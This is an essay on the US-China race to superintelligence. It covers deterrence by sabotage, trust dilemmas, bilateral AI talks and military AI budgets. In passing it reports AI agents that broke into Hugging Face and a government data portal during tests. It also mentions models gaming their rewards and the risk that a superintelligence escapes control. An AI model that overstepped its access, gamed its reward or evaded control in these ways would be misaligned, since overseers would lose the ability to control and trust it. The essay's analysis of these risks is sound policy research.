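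People dispute every step. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, whose combined forecast gave AI a 50% chance of outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047, though many researchers now expect this within a decade. More than half of those surveyed thought there was at least an even chance that technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years of that point. Sceptics reply that even brilliant ideas take time to get through procurement and production. For example, a superintelligence might quickly design a perfect missile interceptor, but factories would still have to make thousands of them.

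The third step depends on the most assumptions. According to Katzke and Futerman, the advantage would be decisive only if it came as a sudden leap, because rivals could match a gradual improvement or intervene to stop it. The new weapon would also have to defeat nuclear retaliation, but James Fearon thinks cheap countermeasures would prevent that. Spies might also copy the winning model, which would shorten any lead.

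The fourth step depends on what China wants, and the last on whether racing is less dangerous than losing. If each of the first four steps had a 70% chance of being true, given the ones before it, there would be only a 24% chance that all four were true. A worst-case planner would race to avoid permanent domination even if the probability were far lower.

### A trust dilemma

Katzke and Futerman set these disputes aside. They grant that superintelligence would bring a decisive advantage and that governments know it, then argue that these assumptions make a race extremely dangerous. If an American superintelligence would leave China defenceless, a rational Chinese government would consider attacking American data centres before the project succeeded. It might use cyberattacks or conventional weapons, hoping to keep the war limited.

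China would have no reason to attack if it did not understand what was at stake, but then it would not be racing either. The United States might try to keep the project secret, but something so large is unlikely to stay secret. China might also choose not to attack because it expected to win the race, in which case the United States could well lose.

Winning the race would be dangerous too. A system that could defeat a superpower's armed forces could also threaten its owner if it escaped control, and the sudden leap in capability that made it decisive would leave little time to test it. Even if the system stayed under control, it would give the people who ran it enormous power at home. Katzke and Futerman doubt that American democracy would survive this.

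They conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma like Jervis's stag hunt, in which each will race only if it doubts that the other will hold back. The following illustrative numbers show how much each outcome is worth to one of the countries.

| | The other country holds back | The other country races |
|---|---|---|
| **This country holds back** | 4 | 0 |
| **This country races** | 3 | 2 |

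Let q be the probability that the other country holds back. Holding back is worth 4q on average, and racing is worth 3q + 2(1 − q), or 2 + q. The two are equal when q is two-thirds, and holding back is better when q is higher. At 90%, for example, holding back is worth 3.6 and racing 2.9.

A worst-case planner ignores q. The worst result of holding back is 0 and the worst result of racing is 2, so he races even if he is 99% sure that the other country will not. If both countries plan this way, each gets 2, when both could have had 4 by holding back.

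If racing alone were worth 5 instead of 3, racing would be the better choice whatever the other country did, and the game would become a prisoner's dilemma. Someone who thinks that the United States could control a superintelligence and use it wisely might well choose 5. Katzke and Futerman's argument therefore depends heavily on the dangers of winning.

The result also depends on the value of 0 assigned to holding back alone. If inspectors could detect a secret programme early enough for the other country to catch up, that value might be 1.5 instead. Restraint would then be the better choice whenever q was above one-third. If the value were above 2, even a worst-case planner would hold back.

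Katzke and Futerman think inspection could work, because a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and separate from the rest of the economy. That looks optimistic in 2026, when the companies that sell chatbots to the public also build the most advanced models and supply them to the Pentagon. Rendall and colleagues add that better algorithms will probably let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware in the long run, which would make inspection harder still.

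### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang suggested a way to discourage racing that requires less trust. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They argued that countries can deter a rival's bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it before it succeeds. They called this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

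Spies or hackers might first secretly sabotage a training run. If that failed, a government could attack the data centre's power supply and cooling, and finally bomb the building. A country that expected to lose its project this way would have less reason to start one, so the threat lowers the value of racing alone in the matrix.

Under nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to retaliate for an attack that everyone can see. A saboteur has to act earlier, on evidence that could also indicate ordinary business. Suppose a rival's companies carry out ten very large training runs over five years, and at most one could lead to a decisive advantage. A worst-case planner who cannot tell which one will sabotage all ten, and at least nine of the attacks will hit commercial projects.

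Rivals could also easily misread the preparations. To make the threat credible, a government would probably have to get its agents or software into the other country's data centres and power grids in advance, and the same access would be useful at the start of a war. Chinese officials would likely see American intruders as a threat, just as Americans saw the Chinese intruders in their power grids.

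Protecting an AI project could cause similar alarm. A company that guards its models against theft also makes them harder to sabotage. A rival might take this as a sign that the company's country is preparing to race without fear of being stopped.

Rendall and colleagues report disagreement over whether cyberattacks could halt a rival's programme. They find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear power over seemingly harmless research, especially while politicians regard superintelligence as science fiction. That could change if one country's AI was visibly and rapidly improving itself, and they note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Katzke and Futerman warn that limited attacks may be more tempting because they seem less likely to provoke full retaliation.

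### Losing the race, starting a war or losing control

In a paper published in October 2026, Rendall and colleagues identify three risks of racing. The most obvious is that the United States could lose, since at most one country can win.

A race could also start a war. AI capabilities are hard to measure, so two governments could both overestimate their strength and expect to win. One of them might enter a confrontation without knowing that the other had already broken into its networks. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, so an AI race would make a crisis over the island more dangerous.

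Finally, people could lose control of the AI itself. Developers train models by rewarding certain behaviour, and capable models often find unintended ways to get the reward. A race would leave less time to solve this problem. It would also make it harder for the two countries to work together on safety, so the outcome for everyone could depend on the least cautious developer.

In the 2023 survey, 40% of researchers thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Rendall and colleagues also point to a 2026 incident in which, during a test, AI agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The incident is good evidence that current systems sometimes break rules, but much weaker evidence of the goals a superintelligence would have.

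Aschenbrenner thought the danger of losing control of AI was a reason to race, because a country with a comfortable lead could use part of it to work on safety. But if China is six months or less behind, as American experts estimated, the United States has at most six months to use, and a planner who assumes China is closer than it looks will use none of them. Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner also assumed China would not attack first and Washington would make safety a priority.

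People who warn about uncontrolled AI also use worst-case reasoning. They argue that because it could end humanity, it would be foolish to ignore the danger even if it will probably never happen. People who want to race say much the same about Chinese dominance. Extinction is worse than defeat, so a planner who looks only at the worst outcome ought to prefer restraint if it would prevent extinction. Restraint might not prevent extinction if the other country would build the same dangerous system anyway.

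### Is China racing?

Rendall and colleagues write that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". They cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, who found that the story that China is racing was "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", some of them technology companies with an interest in it.

Beijing allows many Chinese companies to publish their models for anyone to download, which is fairly good evidence that it does not expect one of those models to become a decisive weapon. The Chinese government's 2017 plan for AI was also mostly about the economy.

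Chinese calls for cooperation on safety are weaker evidence, because a country that is behind would gain if the leader slowed down. The apparent lack of a huge secret project is stronger evidence. Katzke and Futerman think that a superintelligence project would be too large to hide, much as CIA analysts in 1960 thought that 500 Soviet missiles would have required too many construction workers to hide. But China could switch a commercial data centre to such a project without changing much that a satellite could see.

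The evidence against their view comes mostly from Chinese companies. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the AI company DeepSeek, has said his goal is AGI. In September 2025 Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, told a conference that his company was working towards superintelligence. The Chinese government wants China to be the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said China was close enough to the United States in AI to believe it could catch up.

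None of this shows that the Chinese government wants a decisive military advantage from superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues are probably right about its declared policy, but they have less reason to be confident about what it would do if one of its companies came close. An American programme based on the worst case could also help to bring it about because, as they warn, China may feel compelled to race if it comes to believe that the United States is racing.

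They cited Washington's decision to let Nvidia sell its advanced H200 chips to China under certain conditions as evidence that the United States was not consistently racing either. That evidence soon weakened. In November, days before President Trump met President Xi in Shenzhen, the United States moved to further restrict China's access to AI technology, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

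### Calls to slow down

In 2024 Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on 12 September 2026, he proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate the pace of progress, and that countries cooperate globally.

Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators. The Indian news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed on the need to slow down and promised to do the same, while Elon Musk posted "Dario is right". One company can fairly easily keep a promise to admit evaluators, but slowing down alone is much harder because its customers may move to a faster competitor.

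Other company leaders wanted to press on. In August Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had stressed the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

Trump took a similar view, proclaiming "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In late September he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that at the Shenzhen summit on 19 November, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep the technology under human control.

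If Trump meant his slogan literally, he prefers winning alone to mutual restraint, as in a prisoner's dilemma. Proof that China was holding back would then not persuade him to stop.

### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

The US and Chinese governments held a dialogue on AI during trade talks in September 2026, shortly before Xi visited Washington. It was the first under their trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, led the dialogue. At the summit that followed, Trump and Xi agreed to continue it and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents.

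The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the name does not mean that the two countries had agreed to discuss a race to superintelligence. The Chinese text, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), uses "AI" throughout. Trump wrote that Xi seemed to like the new name. China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

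The two governments still had to decide what counts as an incident. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely example was an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. Each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and then the two would have to agree on when to tell each other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected them to focus on serious harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital.

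A channel like this could reduce one danger of deterrence by sabotage, which is that a government might mistake a runaway agent for the start of a sabotage campaign. OpenAI's agents had already broken into an Australian government data portal. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, said it was unclear how Beijing or Washington would convince the other that a similar intrusion was not deliberate. A hotline lets a government deny an attack quickly, but a worst-case planner in the other government may not believe it.

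Bessent expected the two sides to use the next round to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of "keeping human judgment firmly in command". These comparisons would help each country judge how careful the other was, but not whether it was holding back. Chan thought that Trump was more willing to talk because he was confident of the American lead, but called an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". McGuire suggested that current relations might not allow much more than the modest results of the September summit.

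In Shenzhen, Trump and Xi promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough. The two governments had not yet held the second round of the dialogue, which they had scheduled for 27 November.

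## Is it an arms race, and does fear drive it?

Pete Hegseth and Donald Trump call the competition in AI a race, but scholars usually mean something narrower by an arms race. In 1979 the political scientist Michael Wallace defined it as at least two rivals raising their military spending abnormally fast at the same time, because of their rivalry and not for domestic reasons. He put normal growth at 4–5% a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race at more than 10%, sometimes as much as 25%. By this definition, a country can modernise its forces against a rival without being in an arms race.

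### Scharre's objections

Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, applied Wallace's definition to military AI. He thought the United States and China arguably met some of the conditions, since they were roughly comparable in strength and their defence policies were closely linked, but that they did not meet the condition on spending. Bloomberg Government had identified $5 billion for AI research and development in the Pentagon's 2020 budget, about 0.7% of more than $700 billion.

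This test is hard to meet and can miss a race in a single cheap weapon, because Wallace measured growth in the whole military budget, and a small programme can grow very fast without noticeably changing the total. AI spending alone would have to rise from $5 billion to $40 billion in one year to add five percentage points to the growth of a $700 billion budget.

Scharre also objected that AI is not a weapon. Citing a 2018 article by Michael Horowitz, he compared it to electricity, the internal combustion engine and computer networks. China's top economic planning body has likened AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. A country benefits from such a technology mainly by spreading it through its economy, which it can do without taking anything from a rival.

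Comparing AI to electricity is less reassuring than it sounds, because falling behind in a general-purpose technology can be as serious as losing an arms race. China made about a third of the world's manufactured goods in 1790 but only 6% in 1900, after Europe had industrialised. By 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled over 80% of the world's land. Countries can also race in weapons that depend on a general-purpose technology, as Britain and Germany did with battleships, so the comparison fits an office chatbot better than an attack drone.

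Scharre thought "security dilemma" described the situation better than "arms race". His example was poison gas, which Germany developed partly because it feared French work on similar weapons. Its use in the First World War increased the suffering on both sides without giving either much advantage. He did accept the term "arms race" in the biologist's sense, in which predators and prey keep evolving to match each other and neither gains. He feared that armed forces could compete in speed this way until people lost control of the fighting.

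In an October 2025 interview with the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre put AI at roughly 1% of the Pentagon's budget and called the rivalry with China an "adoption competition". He argued that armed forces gain more from working out how to use a new weapon than from getting it first. If he is right, a country does not fall behind just because its rival buys more.

### The spending test in 2026 and 2027

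Whether Scharre's answer still holds depends heavily on what counts as AI. *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub 2026), a Brennan Center for Justice report, puts the Pentagon's 2026 request for "autonomy and autonomous systems" at $13.4 billion. This covers whole drones and remotely operated weapons, not just their software, but leaves out AI for surveillance, maintenance and office work. For 2027 the Pentagon requested $54.6 billion for its autonomous warfare group and $20.6 billion for other autonomous and remotely operated systems.

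| Year | What the figure counts | Billions of dollars | Share of the military budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | AI research and development | 5 | 0.7% |
| 2026 request | Drones and remotely operated weapons | 13.4 | 1.3% |
| 2027 request, broad count | The same, plus defence against drones, logistics and staff | 75.2 | 5.0% |
| 2027 request, narrow count | Software and controls that let drones work together | 4.5 | 0.3% |
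| 2027, if Congress gives the group $4 billion and funds the other systems in full | As in the broad count | 24.6 | About 2% |

On the broad count, the increase from 2026 to 2027 would alone add about six percentage points to the growth of a $1 trillion budget, more than Wallace considered normal for a whole military budget. If Congress gives the group only $4 billion, the increase would add about one point. Both figures exaggerate the growth in AI because the two years do not count quite the same things. The Pentagon's request would therefore change Scharre's answer, but the amounts in the congressional committees' bills would not.

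The whole American military budget would more easily meet the definition of an arms race. It grew by over 13% in 2026, before adjusting for inflation, and Trump asked for another 50% in 2027. But most of that money has nothing to do with AI.

According to Transformer, the Pentagon's AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, or 31% a year. But Bloomberg Government's figure for 2020 was already six times the Pentagon's figure for 2021, so the choice of definition made a bigger difference than three years of growth.

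Brookings' *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026* (2026) counted 472 federal contracts whose descriptions mention AI from October 2016 to January 2022, 489 from then to September 2023, and 1,743 from then to March 2026. That is roughly 7, 24 and 58 a month, though the contracts include civilian ones and vary in size. Some of the growth may also come from a change in wording. Truthout's *Once a Niche Topic in Federal Lobbying, AI Is Now a Major Area of Focus* reports that defence contractors increasingly use the AI label in lobbying for existing work on missile defence, aircraft and ships.

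These figures cover only American spending, and Wallace's definition requires two countries to increase theirs. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times more than the United States on AI. But he was selling AI to the Pentagon, and his figure covered more than weapons. Without a reliable figure for China, nobody can tell whether the two countries meet Wallace's definition.

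Some writers think "race" is still the right word. Ferguson (2026), a historian at the Hoover Institution, describes two "barely controlled" AI races, one between companies and one between superpowers, limited only by money and physical resources. He means AI development in general, which can be a race without being an arms race. Rendall and colleagues do not yet see in AI the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race.

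### Five explanations and what they predict

Wallace's definition also depends on why countries spend, so even a very large drone budget would not count as part of an arms race if its causes were mainly domestic. Countries may spend because they plan for the worst case, but also because companies profit from talk of a race, armed services compete for budgets, governments want dominance as well as safety, or militaries routinely adopt new technology as it becomes available. Each cause would lead to different military purchases.

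| Explanation | Do purchases follow new intelligence about a rival? | Do they fall when the threat is revised downward? | Does reassurance change anything? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case planning | Yes, especially bad news | Slowly, and only when the good news is nearly certain | Only if planners can verify it |
| Companies that profit | Only when it helps to sell something | No, because sellers find another reason | Very little, because sellers dispute it |
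| Services competing for budgets | Each service stresses the threat that its own weapons answer | Only if Congress or another service takes the money | Very little |
| Desire to dominate | No, they continue even when the country is ahead | No, since a weaker rival is easier to dominate | No |
| Adoption of available technology | No, they follow technical advances anywhere | No | No |

Worst-case planning is hard to distinguish from self-interest because it gives bad news more weight than good. A planner who keeps buying weapons after the threat has shrunk may be cautious, or he may be protecting a contractor or a favourite programme. Whether he wants to test his weapons thoroughly may reveal more, because a planner who fears defeat should also fear that they will not work. Someone who mainly wants to sell weapons or protect a budget has less reason to look for faults.

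By that standard, the Pentagon's recent behaviour looks odd. Toh and Ayoub report that Hegseth halved the staff of the office that oversees testing of major weapons and ended its contractor support, although the office was overseeing 268 systems. A frightened planner might do this if he expected war very soon, but otherwise the cuts are evidence that something besides fear is driving the Pentagon's decisions.

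### Companies and the race story

The Transformer article draws on a 2026 paper that its author wrote with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues about how technology companies have used the race with China to seek military contracts, export controls and weaker regulation. The article reports that in 2017 Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to match it. An official eventually decided this was just a sales pitch.

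Companies have also used the race to argue for opposite policies. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has cited the danger from China to call for tighter controls on chip exports, while Nvidia has argued that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Nvidia's policy would let it sell more chips, and Anthropic's would weaken its Chinese competitors. Both companies may be sincere, but officials cannot judge how dangerous China is from the fact that both cite the race.

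Toh and Ayoub describe how closely some of these companies now work with the Pentagon. A former senior director at Anduril became undersecretary of the Army in 2025, though he promised to stay out of most matters affecting the company. The Army also commissioned executives from Palantir, Meta, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab as reserve lieutenant colonels to help guide its AI strategy. In a typical year between 2016 and 2025, Anduril's defence revenue grew by 143% and Palantir's by 54%.

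Anduril and Palantir were still small contractors in 2025, when Anduril earned $912 million from defence and Palantir $903 million, while Lockheed Martin earned $76 billion. Together they received about 0.2% of the military budget, so their sales explain hardly any of its growth. The two companies may have had more influence on how the Pentagon buys AI. In 2021 Congress wrote into law more than 100 recommendations of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, whose chairman, Eric Schmidt, had been chief executive of Google.

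A threat can be real even if companies profit from it. A company can sell officials protection against China only if they already fear China, so its influence and their worst-case planning can reinforce each other.

### Budgets, dominance and new technology

The best evidence for competition between armed services comes from older weapons. In the dispute over the Tallinn system, the services' views of Soviet defences largely matched their interests. Trachtenberg and colleagues quote a history written for the Pentagon that found "complex patterns of mutual influence" between American and Soviet forces. The history rejected sweeping explanations based on action and reaction, Soviet intentions or the momentum of technology, which is a reason to be wary of any single explanation for AI purchases too.

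Emil Michael has suggested that the Pentagon might give up costlier conventional weapons to pay for drones, which may soon test whether the military services mainly protect their budgets. If they do, those that stand to lose ships or aircraft would be expected to resist, even if the evidence about Chinese drones is strong.

American officials openly want to dominate AI. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 begins by saying that the United States is in a race "to achieve global dominance" in the field. A Chinese participant at a conference in Shanghai that month said this made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety rules. Hegseth wanted to go faster even though he believed the United States was already ahead, which fits a desire to dominate better than a fear of being overtaken. But a worst-case planner might doubt that the lead was real.

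Selling chips to China fits neither motive very well. The administration resumed sales of certain Nvidia chips while presenting its plan as a way to win the race, as Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) points out. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said that winning meant having the world run on American technology rather than China's, which is mainly a commercial aim. *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* finds that neither governments nor companies have a clear idea of what winning would look like. Without one, a government trying to win has no obvious point at which to stop spending.

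The adoption of new technology best explains the timing of some purchases. According to Toh and Ayoub, the release of ChatGPT in 2022 spurred the American government to look for military uses of similar models. The Pentagon created a unit for this in 2024 and signed contracts with four companies in July 2025. It was responding to an American product that millions of civilians were using, and it might have done the same if China had had no AI industry.

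The same explanation seems to fit much of Chinese policy. Chan (2026), the Brookings specialist, told a House committee that Chinese policymakers were aiming for a general-purpose technology that would improve many industries and services, not for AGI. But the adoption of civilian AI does not explain why either country wants armed drones.

### What the evidence can decide

Very few of these predictions have faced a clear test. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, on the same day that Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI safety. Sacks then said that R1 showed Trump had been right to revoke the order. R1 could justify the decision, but the timing makes it unlikely that R1 caused it. The episode concerned regulation, but it shows why a speech that mentions a Chinese advance is weak evidence that the advance changed American policy.

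Purchases have sometimes followed news about a rival, as when the 2025 parade in Beijing helped bring Anduril's production forward. But officials justified the much larger drone request for 2027 mainly by citing recent wars. Fear of China probably affected the schedule of some weapons more than the size of the budget.

In September 1961, American intelligence agencies sharply cut their estimate of Soviet missiles. Nothing similar has happened publicly in AI, so nobody knows whether AI purchases would fall if the threat did. When forecasts of Soviet missile defences fell in the late 1960s, American plans changed only slightly. Colonel Wood attributed this to caution, but officers protecting their programmes could have produced the same result. Reassurance has not had a fair test either, because neither country can yet prove restraint in military software.

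The existing data show that fear of China is not the only cause of American purchases, but they cannot show how much that fear contributes. To find out, researchers would need to compare secret estimates of Chinese AI with the budget decisions that followed, and those estimates may not be released for decades.

Researchers could compare the Pentagon with civilian agencies sooner. Brookings counted contracts from across the federal government, and most civilian agencies have no foreign rival to fear. If those agencies adopted AI as quickly as the Pentagon, new technology would explain much of the increase. If the Pentagon adopted it much faster, the difference might come from fear, ambition or a larger budget.

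### The case for arming anyway

A government might need to arm even if companies exaggerate the threat, because restraint can let a rival pull ahead. Trachtenberg and colleagues found no evidence that other countries had matched American restraint on nuclear weapons and missile defence. Franklin Miller, a former Pentagon and White House official, told them that Moscow did not follow when the United States removed multiple warheads from its land-based missiles. Many of their witnesses had worked on American nuclear policy and had reason to defend it. But the case for arming requires only that a rival might not reciprocate, which is also part of the deterrence model.

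The argument is stronger if Scharre is right about adoption. Soldiers cannot learn to use drones they do not have, and a country that waits for proof that China is racing may then need years to train its forces. Charles Glaser, a political scientist whom Scharre cites, argues that arming is sometimes rational even when a rival will respond. A country that fears an attack may well prefer an expensive stalemate to being much weaker.

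One reply is that a country in a hurry may buy weapons that do not work. Suppose it can field either 1,000 hastily tested drones, half of which work in combat, or 700 thoroughly tested ones, 90% of which work. The smaller force has 630 working drones and the larger has 500, but if the country chooses the larger force, a rival that counts drones will still prepare for 1,000.

The Pentagon has made expensive mistakes of this kind. In 2021 it signed a contract worth up to $22 billion with Microsoft for augmented-reality headsets, but officials had not defined basic measures of whether soldiers would be comfortable wearing them. By 2023 the Army had spent about $1.5 billion, and a congressman revealed that most soldiers in a test reported at least one physical impairment. Toh and Ayoub also found that drones from American start-ups performed poorly in Ukraine and that Russian jamming could defeat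 them fairly easily.

Skipping tests can be fatal. Developers of the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that can take off like a helicopter, carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous aerodynamic effect. That effect caused a crash in April 2000 that killed 19 servicemembers. The programme manager said that meeting a funding deadline had mattered more than doing all the tests they could.

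### Does racing lower safety standards?

Scharre argued that armed forces might accept more of these risks if they believed they were in a race. They already tolerate many accidents. Between 2006 and 2020, accidents outside combat killed more than 5,000 American servicemembers, nearly a third of all deaths among them. He also noted that slow bureaucracy does not prevent haste, because officials can rush one stage of a programme and delay another. The F-35 fighter went into production before its first test flight, yet took 25 years from conception to its first operational deployment.

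There is some evidence that fear is lowering safety standards for military AI. In November 2025 the Pentagon said it would put weapons buying on a "wartime footing", with a mandate to accept more risk. Toh and Ayoub attribute the change to fear of losing an AI arms race, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) describes Hegseth's new buying methods as faster but riskier. Fear of China may lower safety standards, but so may ordinary pressure to spend money on time, as when the V-22's developers skipped tests to meet a funding deadline.

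Abiri (2025) doubts in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that a country gains much by giving up safety rules for speed. He notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese AI systems fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, so any lead may not last. If the same is true of military AI, a country that holds back can catch up fairly quickly, which weakens the case for arming early. But armed forces adopt new systems more slowly than companies improve them. Abiri also argues that good regulation can help innovation, though he acknowledges that much of the research concerns environmental rules.

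A country can arm without skipping tests. Scharre recommended that governments invest in testing and publicise it, partly to show rivals that they take safety seriously. Testing would make accidents less likely and weapons more dependable, whatever the country's reason for buying them. It would only partly reassure a rival, since an American drone that works reliably is also a greater threat to China.
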